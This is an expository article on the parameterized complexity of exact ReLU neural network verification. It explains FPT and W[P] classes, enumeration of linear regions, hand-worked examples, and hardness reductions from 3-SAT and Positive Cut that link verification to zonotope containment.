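# Parameterized complexity of neural network verification and zonotope containment: which parameters make exact verification tractable

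## The verification question and how parameterized complexity measures difficulty

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some region. Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, a widely used kind of network that computes piecewise linear functions. A computer can, in principle, decide with certainty whether such a network has a bad input in the region. But every known exact method takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, and there are good reasons to think that no method can avoid this in general. Parameterized complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which features of a problem cause the exponential growth. If the growth came only from the number of input variables, for example, a large network with few input variables might still be easy to verify.

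The practical motive for verification is safety. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, note that neural networks are used in autonomous vehicles and in collision avoidance for drones, and that it is well known that a minor change to an input can produce a badly wrong output.

### ReLU networks and the verification question

A ReLU network passes a vector x of d real numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant, its bias. If the result z is positive, the neuron outputs z; otherwise it outputs 0. This function, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A hidden layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b computes max(0, Wx + b), with the maximum taken separately in each coordinate. The output layer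 computes Wx + b without the maximum.

Conventions for counting layers vary, but here an l-layer network has l − 1 hidden layers followed by the linear output layer, so a 2-layer network has one hidden layer. The input dimension is d, the width (the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer) is n, and the number of bits needed to write down the whole problem, including the weights, is N.

A very small network is enough to show what verification involves. Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and the output

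f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 0.5,

which is the gap between x₁ and x₂, minus one half. Suppose that the inputs are readings from two sensors that measure the same thing, and that a positive output sets off an alarm. At the point (0.5, 0.5) the output is −0.5 and there is no alarm. Now let each reading be off by up to 0.2. Both readings then lie between 0.3 and 0.7, they differ by at most 0.4, and the output never exceeds −0.1. That is a proof of robustness at this level of error. With errors of up to 0.3 the property fails, because the input (0.8, 0.2) gives an output of 0.1. The failures fill only two small triangles in the corners of the square of possible readings, 1/36 of its area, so a person who tried twenty random points would miss them more often than not.

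The verification question is whether a given network f maps every point of an input set X into an output set Y. The sets are usually balls or defined by linear inequalities. For a network that sorts images of digits into ten classes, X might be a box around one image and Y the set of outputs in which the correct class has the highest score, defined by nine linear inequalities.

When linear inequalities describe both X and Y, the question reduces to one about single-output networks. Y then consists of the outputs y that satisfy v·y ≤ u for each of several pairs (v, u). Since the output layer is linear, v and u can be folded into it, which gives, for each pair, a network with the same hidden layers and the single output v·f(x) − u. The original property holds exactly when none of these networks is positive anywhere on X. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*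 (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) also treats output sets one inequality at a time.

We can also encode the region X in the network. For each inequality c·x ≤ e that defines X, we add a neuron that computes max(0, c·x − e), which is 0 when x satisfies the inequality and the size of the violation otherwise. We then subtract a large multiple of the sum of these neurons from the output. This leaves the output unchanged inside X, while outside X the penalty exceeds any increase in the original output, because a piecewise linear function can only rise at a bounded rate as x moves away from X. A multiplier with a modest number of digits is large enough. In a deeper network, one extra neuron per layer carries the sum forward.

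The remaining problem, called positivity, is to decide whether some x in d-dimensional space satisfies f(x) > 0. Any such x is a counterexample to the property, which holds if none exists. Most hardness results on verification are about positivity. They also apply to verification in general, because positivity is the complement of a special case of it.

### Why a counterexample is easy to check

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with input length. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of extra information that lets an algorithm confirm the answer in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a certificate.

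Positivity is in NP. One certificate is the activation pattern, which records which hidden neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every maximum becomes either its argument or zero, so f is a single affine function on the piece of input space with that pattern (a linear region). Solving a linear program then determines whether f is positive somewhere on that piece. A linear program maximizes a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. The theory of linear programming also guarantees a solution with few digits, so a suitable input x can itself serve as a certificate. In the 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues use certificates of this kind to show that a network is not injective, meaning that it maps two different inputs to the same output. Their certificate is a pair of regions, and solving a linear program determines whether the regions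 contain two such inputs.

Verification is in coNP because a counterexample is a short certificate that the property fails. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for a property that holds. A naive proof would have to check every activation pattern, and a network with m hidden neurons could have up to 2^m of them.

The problem is also coNP-hard, meaning that every problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time verifier would imply P = NP. According to Froese and colleagues, Katz and co-workers gave the original argument for networks with one hidden layer, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in it and adapted it to networks with a single output. Both arguments used the unit cube as the input region, which left open whether verification might be easier for other regions. The 2024 paper proved coNP-hardness for every input region that contains a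 ball.

### Measuring difficulty by more than size

A statement of coNP-hardness relates running time only to the total input length N. Yet of two networks with the same total length, one can have five inputs and thousands of neurons while the other has thousands of inputs and few neurons. Downey and Thilikos (2011), in *Confronting intractability via parameters*, observe that real-life computational tasks are hardly ever described by their size alone. A parameterized problem therefore pairs each instance with a number k, the parameter, which can be any quantity that might be small, such as the input dimension, the depth or the number of neurons.

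The vertex cover problem is a standard illustration of parameterized complexity. *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) opens with a version of it in which the security guard of a bar in a small Norwegian town knows everyone, including who is likely to start a fight. Suppose the guard can turn away at most k of n guests and wants no hostile pair inside. Trying every group of k guests takes roughly n^k steps. A much better method is to pick any hostile pair and try refusing each of the two in turn, since at least one must stay out. In each case, the guard picks another hostile pair from the remaining guests and repeats the process until no refusals are left. This gives at most 2^k branches, with a little work in each.

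A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if it has an algorithm of this second type, with a running time of f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where f is any function of k alone and the polynomial's exponent does not depend on k. A problem is in the class XP if for each fixed k there is a polynomial-time algorithm, with an exponent that may grow with k, as in n^k. Every FPT problem is in XP, but some problems in XP are provably not FPT.

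Both kinds of algorithm are "polynomial for constant k", but their running times can be very different. The table uses n = 1000, with the input dimension d as the parameter.

| d | n^d (XP) | 2^d · n² (FPT) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^6 | 4 × 10^6 |
| 5 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 10 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 20 | 10^60 | 10^12 |

At a billion steps per second, the FPT algorithm finishes the case d = 10 in about a second, while the XP algorithm needs about 30 trillion years. Doubling the width multiplies the FPT running time by 4 and the XP running time by 1024. An FPT algorithm can still be slow. With d = 40, the table's FPT algorithm would run for about 35 years, and the definition of FPT allows functions f that grow much faster than 2^d. For d = 2, the XP algorithm is faster than the FPT algorithm.

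### How to show that a problem is probably not FPT

To argue that a problem has no FPT algorithm, complexity theorists translate a problem they already believe to be hard into it. They use a parameterized reduction, which runs in FPT time and turns an instance with parameter k into an equivalent instance whose parameter k′ is at most g(k), for some function g. An FPT algorithm for the target problem would then give one for the source problem.

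Ordinary NP-hardness proofs carry no such guarantee. In the bar example, the guard can keep the peace by turning away k of the n guests exactly when the other n − k guests include no hostile pair. Finding a large peaceful group (an independent set, in graph terms) therefore reduces to vertex cover, and the reduction is valid in the ordinary sense. But finding a peaceful group of 10 among 1000 guests this way means running the vertex cover algorithm with parameter 990, and 2^990 branches are too many to search. Vertex cover is FPT in the number of people turned away, but independent set is almost certainly not FPT in the size of the peaceful group. The same is true of clique, the problem of finding k vertices that are all joined to one another, because swapping joined and unjoined pairs turns either problem into the other without changing k.

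Likewise, the classical hardness of verification does not establish how difficulty depends on the input dimension. Froese and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that standard NP-hardness reductions let the input dimension grow without restriction. A reduction from a logical formula might, for instance, use one network input for each variable. Such reductions do not rule out a verification algorithm that runs in 2^d · N² steps, which would be impractically slow on networks with many inputs but fast on a controller with ten.

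The W-hierarchy classifies problems that seem to lie outside FPT. It is defined using Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates into one output. Weighted circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether setting exactly k of a circuit's inputs to true can make its output true. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of gates with three or more inputs on any path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to W[t] if it has a parameterized reduction to weighted circuit satisfiability on circuits whose weft is at most t and whose depth, counting gates of every size, is bounded by a constant.

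Independent set is in W[1], at the bottom of the scale. Its circuit has one input for each vertex. For each edge, a two-input OR gate checks that at least one endpoint is unchosen, and a single large AND gate combines the results. Any path passes through only one large gate, so the weft is 1. Dominating set requires every vertex to be chosen or have a chosen neighbor. Its circuit has a large OR gate for each vertex, followed by a large AND gate, so the weft is 2 and the problem is in W[2].

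Dropping the bounds on weft and depth gives the class W[P], and the classes line up as follows:

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP.

Most researchers believe that all of these inclusions are strict. At least one must be, since FPT and XP differ. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] has a parameterized reduction to it. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence against an FPT algorithm, much as NP-hardness is strong evidence against a polynomial-time one. Hardness for a higher level is safer evidence, because it would still count against an FPT algorithm even if W[1] turned out to equal FPT.

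W[P] can also be defined in terms of certificates, which is easier to apply to networks. A problem is in W[P] if every "yes" instance has a certificate of at most f(k) · log N bits that can be checked in FPT time. An activation pattern is too long to be the certificate because it takes one bit per neuron. For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues instead describe a linear region by d + 1 of its corners, cutting the region off with a large box if necessary, and describe each corner by at most d of the hyperplanes that meet there. This takes on the order of d² · log(n + 2d) bits. The average of the corners lies inside the region, so evaluating the network there recovers the whole activation pattern. Positivity for one hidden layer, with d as the parameter, is therefore in W[P].

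Verification means checking that no positive point exists, so its results often carry the prefix "co". *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines co-C as the class C with yes-instances and no-instances exchanged. The prefix doesn't affect tractability, because flipping the answer of an FPT algorithm for positivity gives an FPT algorithm for its complement. W[1]-hardness of positivity is therefore equally strong evidence against an FPT algorithm for verification.

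Some parameters help even less. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at some constant. The textbook example is coloring a graph so that neighboring vertices get different colors, with the number of colors as the parameter, since the problem is NP-hard with three colors. Unless P = NP, a para-NP-hard problem isn't even in XP. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues shows that positivity is para-NP-hard with d as the parameter when the number of layers is unlimited, because it is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. A small d can therefore make positivity tractable only if depth is also limited.

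W[1]-hardness is evidence against running times of the form f(d) · N^c with a constant c, but it doesn't exclude N raised to the square root of d, which at d = 100 would mean an exponent of 10 instead of 100. To exclude that as well, researchers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with m variables in 2^o(m) time, where o(m) is an exponent that grows more slowly than m. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three literals each. Under ETH, no algorithm finds a clique of size k in time ρ(k) · n^o(k) for any function ρ, so the exponent of n has to grow at least in proportion to k. If a parameterized reduction from clique produces networks with d at most a constant multiple of k, the same bound applies to d. ETH is a stronger assumption than FPT ≠ W[1], which it implies and which itself implies P ≠ NP. Nobody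 has proved any of the three.

### Why small input dimension is a natural hope

The input dimension has received the most attention of any parameter, partly because it is often small. A collision-avoidance controller may need only a few inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, even if its network has many neurons. An image classifier needs far more, with 784 inputs for even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels.

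Froese and colleagues mention another reason, the common assumption that high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. This assumption helps verification most directly when the surface is flat. If the relevant inputs have the form x = Az + c for a vector z of k coordinates, one can absorb A and c into the first layer and obtain an equivalent network with k inputs. For a curved surface, one would have to put another network in front to map k coordinates onto the surface, which adds depth. The usual robustness question for an image also covers every small change to the pixels, including changes that move the image off the surface, so d remains the number of pixels.

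Results on related problems were also somewhat encouraging. For training quantized networks, whose weights come from a restricted set of values, Ganian et al. (2026) found in *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* that small depth and width do not lead to FPT algorithms, but that small input dimension and width do if either the output dimension or the error bound is also small. On a problem closer to verification, the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gave an algorithm that runs in (d + 1)^d times polynomial time and decides whether a single ReLU layer is injective, so that problem is FPT in d.

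In 2025 it was still open whether positivity with one hidden layer is FPT with respect to d. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) posed the question in *Open Problem*, a note presented at the Conference on Learning Theory. They recorded that the problem is NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time when d is constant, which places it in XP.

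## Exact verification by enumerating linear regions

The most direct exact method lists every linear region of the network and solves a linear program on each. Its running time depends mainly on the number of regions. A network with n hidden neurons could have 2^n activation patterns, but most of them never occur when the input dimension d is small. For networks with one hidden layer, positivity can therefore be decided in polynomial time for each fixed d.

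### How neurons cut up the input space

A neuron in the first hidden layer computes max(0, w·x + b). It switches between off and on where w·x + b = 0, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general. The n neurons of one hidden layer give n hyperplanes, which form a hyperplane arrangement. The regions between the hyperplanes are called cells. All points inside a cell have the same activation pattern, so the network is affine there.

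In the two-sensor example, both neurons switch between on and off at the line x₁ = x₂, which divides the inputs into two cells. The output is x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 on one cell and x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 on the other, and no input turns both neurons on. The line has its own pattern, with both neurons off, but it borders both cells and the output is continuous, so either formula gives the right value there. An exact method can therefore ignore such lower-dimensional regions and check only the full-dimensional ones.

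In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most

(n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose d)

cells, a result that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975. One way to prove it is to add the hyperplanes one at a time, an induction that Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also use. Let r(n, d) be the largest possible number of cells. The n-th hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1, and the earlier hyperplanes cut it into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old cell in two, so r(n, d) is at most r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1). The binomial coefficients obey the same rule (it is how Pascal's triangle works), and the sum follows. In the plane, the n-th line adds at most n cells.

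For n = 100, the bound is 5,051 cells with d = 2, about 79 million with d = 5 and about 1.9 × 10^13 with d = 10. The number of conceivable patterns is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, for every d. For fixed d, the bound grows like n^d/d!. Once d reaches n, however, the sum equals 2^n, so the bound excludes no patterns for an image classifier with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) states that an arrangement attains the bound exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, meaning, roughly, that shifting them slightly doesn't change the number of cells. It also proves a sharper bound for other arrangements, with the rank of the weight matrix W in place of d. If all 100 neurons of the image classifier responded only to the same three weighted sums of pixels, the rank would be 3 and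 there would be at most 166,751 cells.

### Finding the cells

At most 5,051 of the 2^100 patterns occur, but a verifier still has to find them. A linear program can test any one pattern. It looks for a point x and the largest number t ≤ 1 such that w·x + b ≥ t for every hyperplane where the pattern requires the positive side, and −(w·x + b) ≥ t for every hyperplane where it requires the negative side. If the largest t is positive, the pattern occurs and x lies inside its cell.

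*Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018), a statistics paper that needs the same enumeration, calls running this test on all 2^n patterns "computationally ridiculous". But when there are fewer hyperplanes than inputs, most patterns may occur, as *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) points out, so trying them all wastes little computation.

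A better approach adds the hyperplanes one at a time, as in the counting proof. The verifier keeps a list of the current cells and a point inside each. The cell reaches the side of the new hyperplane that contains its point, and a linear program tests whether it also reaches the other side. For 100 lines in the plane, this takes about 167,000 linear programs, which a computer can easily solve.

Other methods move from each cell to its neighbors, crossing one hyperplane at a time. The first of these, which David Avis and Komei Fukuda published in 1996, solves on the order of n·d linear programs per cell, according to *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022). This is an advantage when the arrangement has far fewer cells than the maximum. Memory also matters, since storing 10^13 cells is impractical. *Enumeration of Enumeration Algorithms*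 (2016) lists an algorithm with the same running time whose memory use grows only in proportion to n·d.

### ComputeRegions: splitting regions layer by layer

Neurons in the second hidden layer no longer switch along a single hyperplane, because their inputs are different affine functions of x in different first-layer cells. Inside one cell the boundary is still a piece of a hyperplane, but it may bend or stop at the cell's border.

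The ComputeRegions algorithm, in the September 2026 version of the paper by Froese and colleagues, goes through the layers in order and keeps a list of regions. For each region, it stores the inequalities that define the region and the affine map from x to the preactivations of the next layer (the values that the neurons compute before taking the maximum).

1. Start with the whole input space as the only region, with no inequalities and with the map W₁x + b₁.
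2. For each region on the list, take the hyperplanes where one of the next layer's preactivations is zero, and list the cells of this arrangement. Each cell corresponds to a set I of neurons that are on.
3. For each cell, add its inequalities to those of the region. Use linear programming to test whether the resulting set still has dimension d, and drop it if not.
4. For each set that remains, compute the next affine map. This means replacing the rows of all neurons outside I by zeros, then applying the weights and biases of the following layer.
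5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer. After the last one, the stored map gives the output of the network.

A tiny network that Serra and colleagues draw is convenient for a run by hand. It has one input x, two neurons a and b in the first hidden layer, and one neuron c in the second:

h_a = max(0, x), h_b = max(0, 1 − x), h_c = max(0, 4h_a + 2h_b − 3).

Let the output be h_c. The first layer switches at x = 0 and x = 1, which gives three regions. For x ≤ 0, only b is on, and the preactivation of c is 2(1 − x) − 3 = −2x − 1, which is zero at x = −1/2, so the region splits there. Between 0 and 1, both a and b are on, and the preactivation is 2x − 1, so the region splits at x = 1/2. For x ≥ 1, only a is on, and the preactivation is 4x − 3, which is zero at x = 3/4. Step 2 therefore lists the two cells x ≤ 3/4 and x ≥ 3/4. The first does not intersect x ≥ 1, so step 3 drops it, leaving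 five regions in total.

| Region | Neurons on | Output | Largest output for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1/2 | b, c | −2x − 1 | 1, at x = −1 |
| −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | b | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | a, b | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | a, b, c | 2x − 1 | 1, at x = 1 |
| x ≥ 1 | a, c | 4x − 3 | 1, at x = 1 |

The last column shows the verification step. Suppose the output must not exceed 1 for any x between −1 and 1. Solving one linear program per region gives the largest output in that region. None of the five maxima exceeds 1, so the property holds. If x may go up to 1.1, the output reaches 1.4 in the last region and the property fails.

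In general, let P be the input region, and let the allowed outputs be those y with v·y ≤ u for each of several pairs (v, u). For every linear region C and every pair, a linear program maximizes v·f(x) over x in C ∩ P. The property holds exactly when no maximum exceeds the corresponding u.

### The running time

By the cell bound, step 2 splits each region into at most on the order of n^d parts. One hidden layer therefore gives on the order of n^d regions, two give n^(2d), and the ℓ − 1 hidden layers of an ℓ-layer network give n^((ℓ−1)d). The work on each part is polynomial in N, the length of the whole input in bits. A region has at most n inequalities for each layer processed so far, and the numbers in them keep a polynomial number of digits. The last layer dominates the total, so ComputeRegions runs in time

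n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N).

Solving the linear programs in the verification step adds only another polynomial factor. With two inputs and 100 neurons per layer, two hidden layers can produce up to 5,051² (about 25.5 million) regions, and three can produce up to about 1.3 × 10^11.

Some networks come close to these figures. Serra and colleagues cite a lower bound by Guido Montúfar and co-workers, which shows that some network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has at least 50² × 5,051 regions, about 12.6 million. Trained networks can have far fewer, but a verifier that visits every region can't have a much better worst-case guarantee for networks of a given shape.

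A narrow layer lowers the factor that each later layer contributes to the bound. Montúfar also shows that d in each layer's factor can be replaced by the smallest of d and the widths of the layers up to that point. If the first hidden layer has three neurons, each later layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about n³, even with 784 inputs.

Froese and colleagues use the list of regions for several other tasks, all within the same running time:

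- **Positivity.** This is verification with P equal to the whole space and the single output constraint f(x) ≤ 0.
- **Maximum over a polyhedron.** The answer is the largest of the maxima over the individual regions.
- **Zero function.** To decide whether the network outputs 0 everywhere, the verifier checks the two constraints f(x) ≤ 0 and −f(x) ≤ 0.
- **Surjectivity.** A network with one output is surjective if it takes every real value. This happens exactly when the same network with all biases set to zero has both a positive and a negative output, so two positivity checks are enough.
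- **Lipschitz constant.** On each region the gradient is constant, and the largest gradient, measured in the appropriate norm, gives the answer.

### Earlier bounds for a fixed number of inputs

Ferlez and Shoukry had already proved the result for one hidden layer in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020). They were interested in controllers, where the number of inputs is fixed by the machine and a designer may run the verifier many times. The known hardness proofs didn't cover this case because they let the number of inputs grow.

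Their algorithm also lists the cells and solves a linear program for each output constraint. With m outputs and q output constraints, its running time is at most on the order of

q · m · d² · n^(d+2)/d!

times the cost of one linear program. The exponent d + 2 looks worse than the d in the bound of Froese and colleagues, but the factor poly(N) in the later bound can hide any fixed power of n. For one hidden layer, the two results therefore agree on how the exponent depends on d. The earlier one also keeps the division by d!, which is a large saving in practice. For n = 100 and d = 10, n^d is 10^20, several million times the maximum number of cells.

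Ferlez and Shoukry proved a second bound for two-level lattice (TLL) networks. A TLL network with one output computes K affine functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, and outputs the largest of the M minima. The verifier divides the input space along the K(K − 1)/2 hyperplanes on which two of the K functions are equal, so it doesn't have to split regions layer by layer, even though a ReLU network needs several layers to compute the output. Within each cell, the order of the functions is fixed, so a few comparisons show which one is the output. The running time grows with K^(2d+3), and depth doesn't appear in the exponent.

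This doesn't make deep networks easy to verify in general. In some, the number of distinct affine pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a TLL network that computes the same function must include every piece among its K functions. Ferlez and Shoukry stress that their bounds concern the size of a network and don't account for how much a network of that size can express.

They also tested the method on random TLL networks with two inputs, one output and K between 8 and 64, using 24 processor cores. The time to list the regions grew almost exactly in proportion to their number. For K = 64 there are 2,016 lines, which can make at most about 2 million cells, and the real number is slightly lower because many of the lines meet in common points. Checking whether a controller keeps a linear system inside a given set was usually faster than checking a random output constraint,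 but every set in the test failed the property, so the program could nearly always stop early at a counterexample. Because d = 2 throughout, the experiment supports the claim about how running time grows with network size but doesn't test what happens with more inputs.

### A short certificate for one hidden layer

Listing all the cells is not always the best method. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective this way takes about min(2^n, n^d) steps, while the (d + 1)^d algorithm of Froese and colleagues does not require the full list. For positivity, their 2026 paper shows that the exponent must grow in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

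The difficulty of positivity with one hidden layer also has an upper bound. The problem is in W[P] because d + 1 corners of a cell form a short certificate. A counterexample x may not be short enough to serve as the certificate, because the number of digits in its coordinates can grow with N itself.

The two-dimensional case shows why it takes d + 1 corners to get a point strictly inside a region. If two corners of a polygon are adjacent, their midpoint lies on an edge, where some neuron is exactly at its switching point. Three corners form a triangle, and their average lies strictly inside the polygon. In d dimensions, the average of d + 1 corners lies strictly inside the region if the corners don't all lie in one hyperplane.

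Some cells have no corners, such as the two half-planes in the two-sensor example. The proof therefore adds a box whose coordinates run from −M to M and counts its 2d sides as additional hyperplanes. The cell x₁ ≥ x₂ then becomes a triangle with corners (−M, −M), (M, −M) and (M, M). Their average is (M/3, −M/3), where the first neuron is on and the second is off, which is the correct pattern for this cell.

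The box has to be large enough to reach into every cell. Froese and colleagues show that M = 2^B is enough, with B = 4d²(d + 1)(N + 1), because the linear program that tests a pattern always has a solution with few digits. M is huge for any realistic network, but it has only B + 1 binary digits, so calculating with it still takes polynomial time.

To check a certificate, the verifier finds each corner by solving a system of linear equations, runs the network on the average of the corners, and solves one linear program to determine whether the output is positive anywhere on that cell. A false certificate can't produce a wrong "yes", because the verifier answers "yes" only after finding an input with a positive output.

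The certificate consists of d(d + 1) indices, each between 1 and n + 2d. With d = 2 and n = 1000, this is six 10-bit indices, or 60 bits, compared with 1000 bits for the activation pattern. With d = 10 and n = 100, the certificate takes 770 bits, which is longer than the 100-bit activation pattern. The definition of W[P] concerns only growth, and for fixed d the certificate grows like log n while the pattern grows like n. The certificate does not lead to a faster algorithm, since trying all possible certificates would take roughly n^(d(d+1)) steps, far more than listing the cells.

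For networks with a single input, Froese and colleagues give a similar certificate that works at any depth, with the number of layers ℓ as the parameter. Every region is then an interval, which can shrink from layer to layer. For each endpoint at each hidden layer, the certificate records either which neuron creates the new endpoint or that the old one remains. In the hand-worked example, the region from 1/2 to 1 starts as the interval between the switching points of a and b. At the second layer, c creates the new left endpoint and the right endpoint remains. Two choices per hidden layer take on the order of ℓ · log N bits, so positivity with one input is in W[P] for the parameter ℓ.

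For one hidden layer and any number of inputs, the certificate made of corners also puts surjectivity and the Lipschitz constant in W[P] with respect to d. Deciding whether one zonotope fails to fit inside another is also in W[P] with respect to d, because it is equivalent to positivity for a network with one hidden layer and no biases.

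## One hidden layer: verification as zonotope containment

Listing the cells of a network with one hidden layer becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and hardness proofs published since 2017 suggest that every other exact method takes exponential time too. Over time, these proofs have been extended to simpler networks, and they now cover those with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. For these networks, verification is equivalent to deciding whether one zonotope, a kind of symmetric shape with flat sides, lies inside another.

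### The first hardness proofs

The original argument appeared in *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz and co-workers introduced a verifier and tested it on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The proof translates 3-SAT into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A negated variable has the value 1 − x. For each clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

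1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up these numbers. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the sum can reach the number of clauses.

This only works if every input is 0 or 1. Linear inequalities can't enforce that, since they can only keep x between 0 and 1. The proof therefore adds another output for each input,

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

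and requires it to lie between 0 and a small number ε. The requirement was supposed to exclude every x that isn't close to 0 or 1. In fact it excludes nothing, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. At x = 1/2, for example, both terms are zero. If all the inputs are 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so the construction accepts every formula, including the unsatisfiable ones.

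Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with the expression |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which takes two neurons and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also filled a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and co-workers had used a counterexample as the certificate without showing that one with few digits exists.

An earlier version of Sälzer and Lange's work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that one hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness. For deeper networks, they proved that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is one of three fixed values: zero, one negative number and one positive number.

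*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) proves that it is hard even to approximate, within a guaranteed ratio, the size of the smallest change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. The proof is a reduction from Set Cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the given sets as possible. According to Froese and colleagues, the result requires that the number of layers be unlimited.

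### A formula as a network

The one-hidden-layer reduction is short enough to check by hand. Up to a constant, the network of Sälzer and Lange computes

f(x) = − Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) − Σ max(0, 1 − s_C(x)).

The first sum runs over the m variables and the second over the clauses C, and s_C(x) is the sum of the three literal values in C. Each clause uses one neuron, and each variable uses two because min(x, 1 − x) equals 1/2 − max(0, 1/2 − x) − max(0, x − 1/2).

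The input region is the box in which every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The function f subtracts a penalty for every input that isn't 0 or 1 and another for every clause whose literal values add up to less than 1. The output is therefore never positive, and it is 0 exactly when x is a satisfying assignment.

The assignment (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfies the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄), so f is 0 there. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the first clause fails and f is −1. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), where the original proof fails, no clause has a penalty, but each variable has a penalty of 1/2, so f is −2. At (0.3, 0, 0, 0) the first clause has a penalty of only 0.7, but x₁ has a penalty of 0.3, so f is still −1.

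This trade-off holds in general, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, f is at most −1 on the whole box. To prove this, we take any x in the box and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded point is an assignment, so it violates some clause. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the distances by which rounding moved the three variables in that clause. All three literals are 0 after rounding, so they were r₁, r₂ and r₃ before. With r = r₁ + r₂ + r₃, the clause penalty is max(0, 1 − r) and the three variable penalties add up to r, so the total is at least 1. The argument needs three different variables in the clause, which we can ensure by deleting repeated literals and dropping clauses that are always true.

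The property "f is at most −1/2 on the box" therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A polynomial-time verifier for networks with one hidden layer and one output would decide 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The input dimension d of this network equals m, the number of variables, so the reduction alone gives no information about networks with few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* have 300 neurons each but only five inputs, and a formula with five variables has only 32 assignments, which a computer can check instantly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no verifier runs in 2^o(d) times polynomial time, because such a verifier would solve 3-SAT in 2^o(m) time. A fixed-parameter algorithm in d could still exist.

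### Hardness for any input region

The 3-SAT proofs depend on the unit cube, because its corners serve as the possible assignments. Froese and colleagues (2024) avoided this by starting from a graph problem called Positive Cut. Each edge of the graph has an integer weight, which may be negative, and the problem is to decide whether the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

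The corresponding network has one input per vertex and computes

f(x) = Σ w(i, j) · |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

summed over the edges. Each absolute value takes two neurons, like the gap between the readings in the two-sensor example. If xᵢ is 1 for the vertices in one group and 0 for the others, f(x) is exactly the weight of the cut between the groups. A positive cut therefore gives a positive output.

For the converse, every input breaks down into cuts. For example, on a triangle with weight 3 between vertices 1 and 2 and weight −2 on the other two edges, the input (0, 2, 3) gives the output 3 · 2 − 2 · 3 − 2 · 1 = −2. As a threshold moves from 0 to 3, it separates the vertices below it from those above it. Between 0 and 2, it cuts off vertex 1, and the cut has weight 3 − 2 = 1. Between 2 and 3, it cuts off vertex 3, and the cut has weight −2 − 2 = −4. Multiplying each weight by the length of its interval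 and adding the results gives 2 · 1 + 1 · (−4) = −2, which matches the output. Since the output is always a sum of this kind, it can be positive only if some cut has positive weight.

Positive Cut is itself NP-complete. Froese and colleagues gave a reduction from Densest Cut, the problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be split into two groups so that edges make up more than a given fraction a/b of the pairs separated. Up to a common factor, they gave weight b − a to each pair joined by an edge and −a to every other pair. A cut's weight is then b times the number of edges cut minus a times the number of pairs separated, which is positive exactly when the fraction exceeds a/b.

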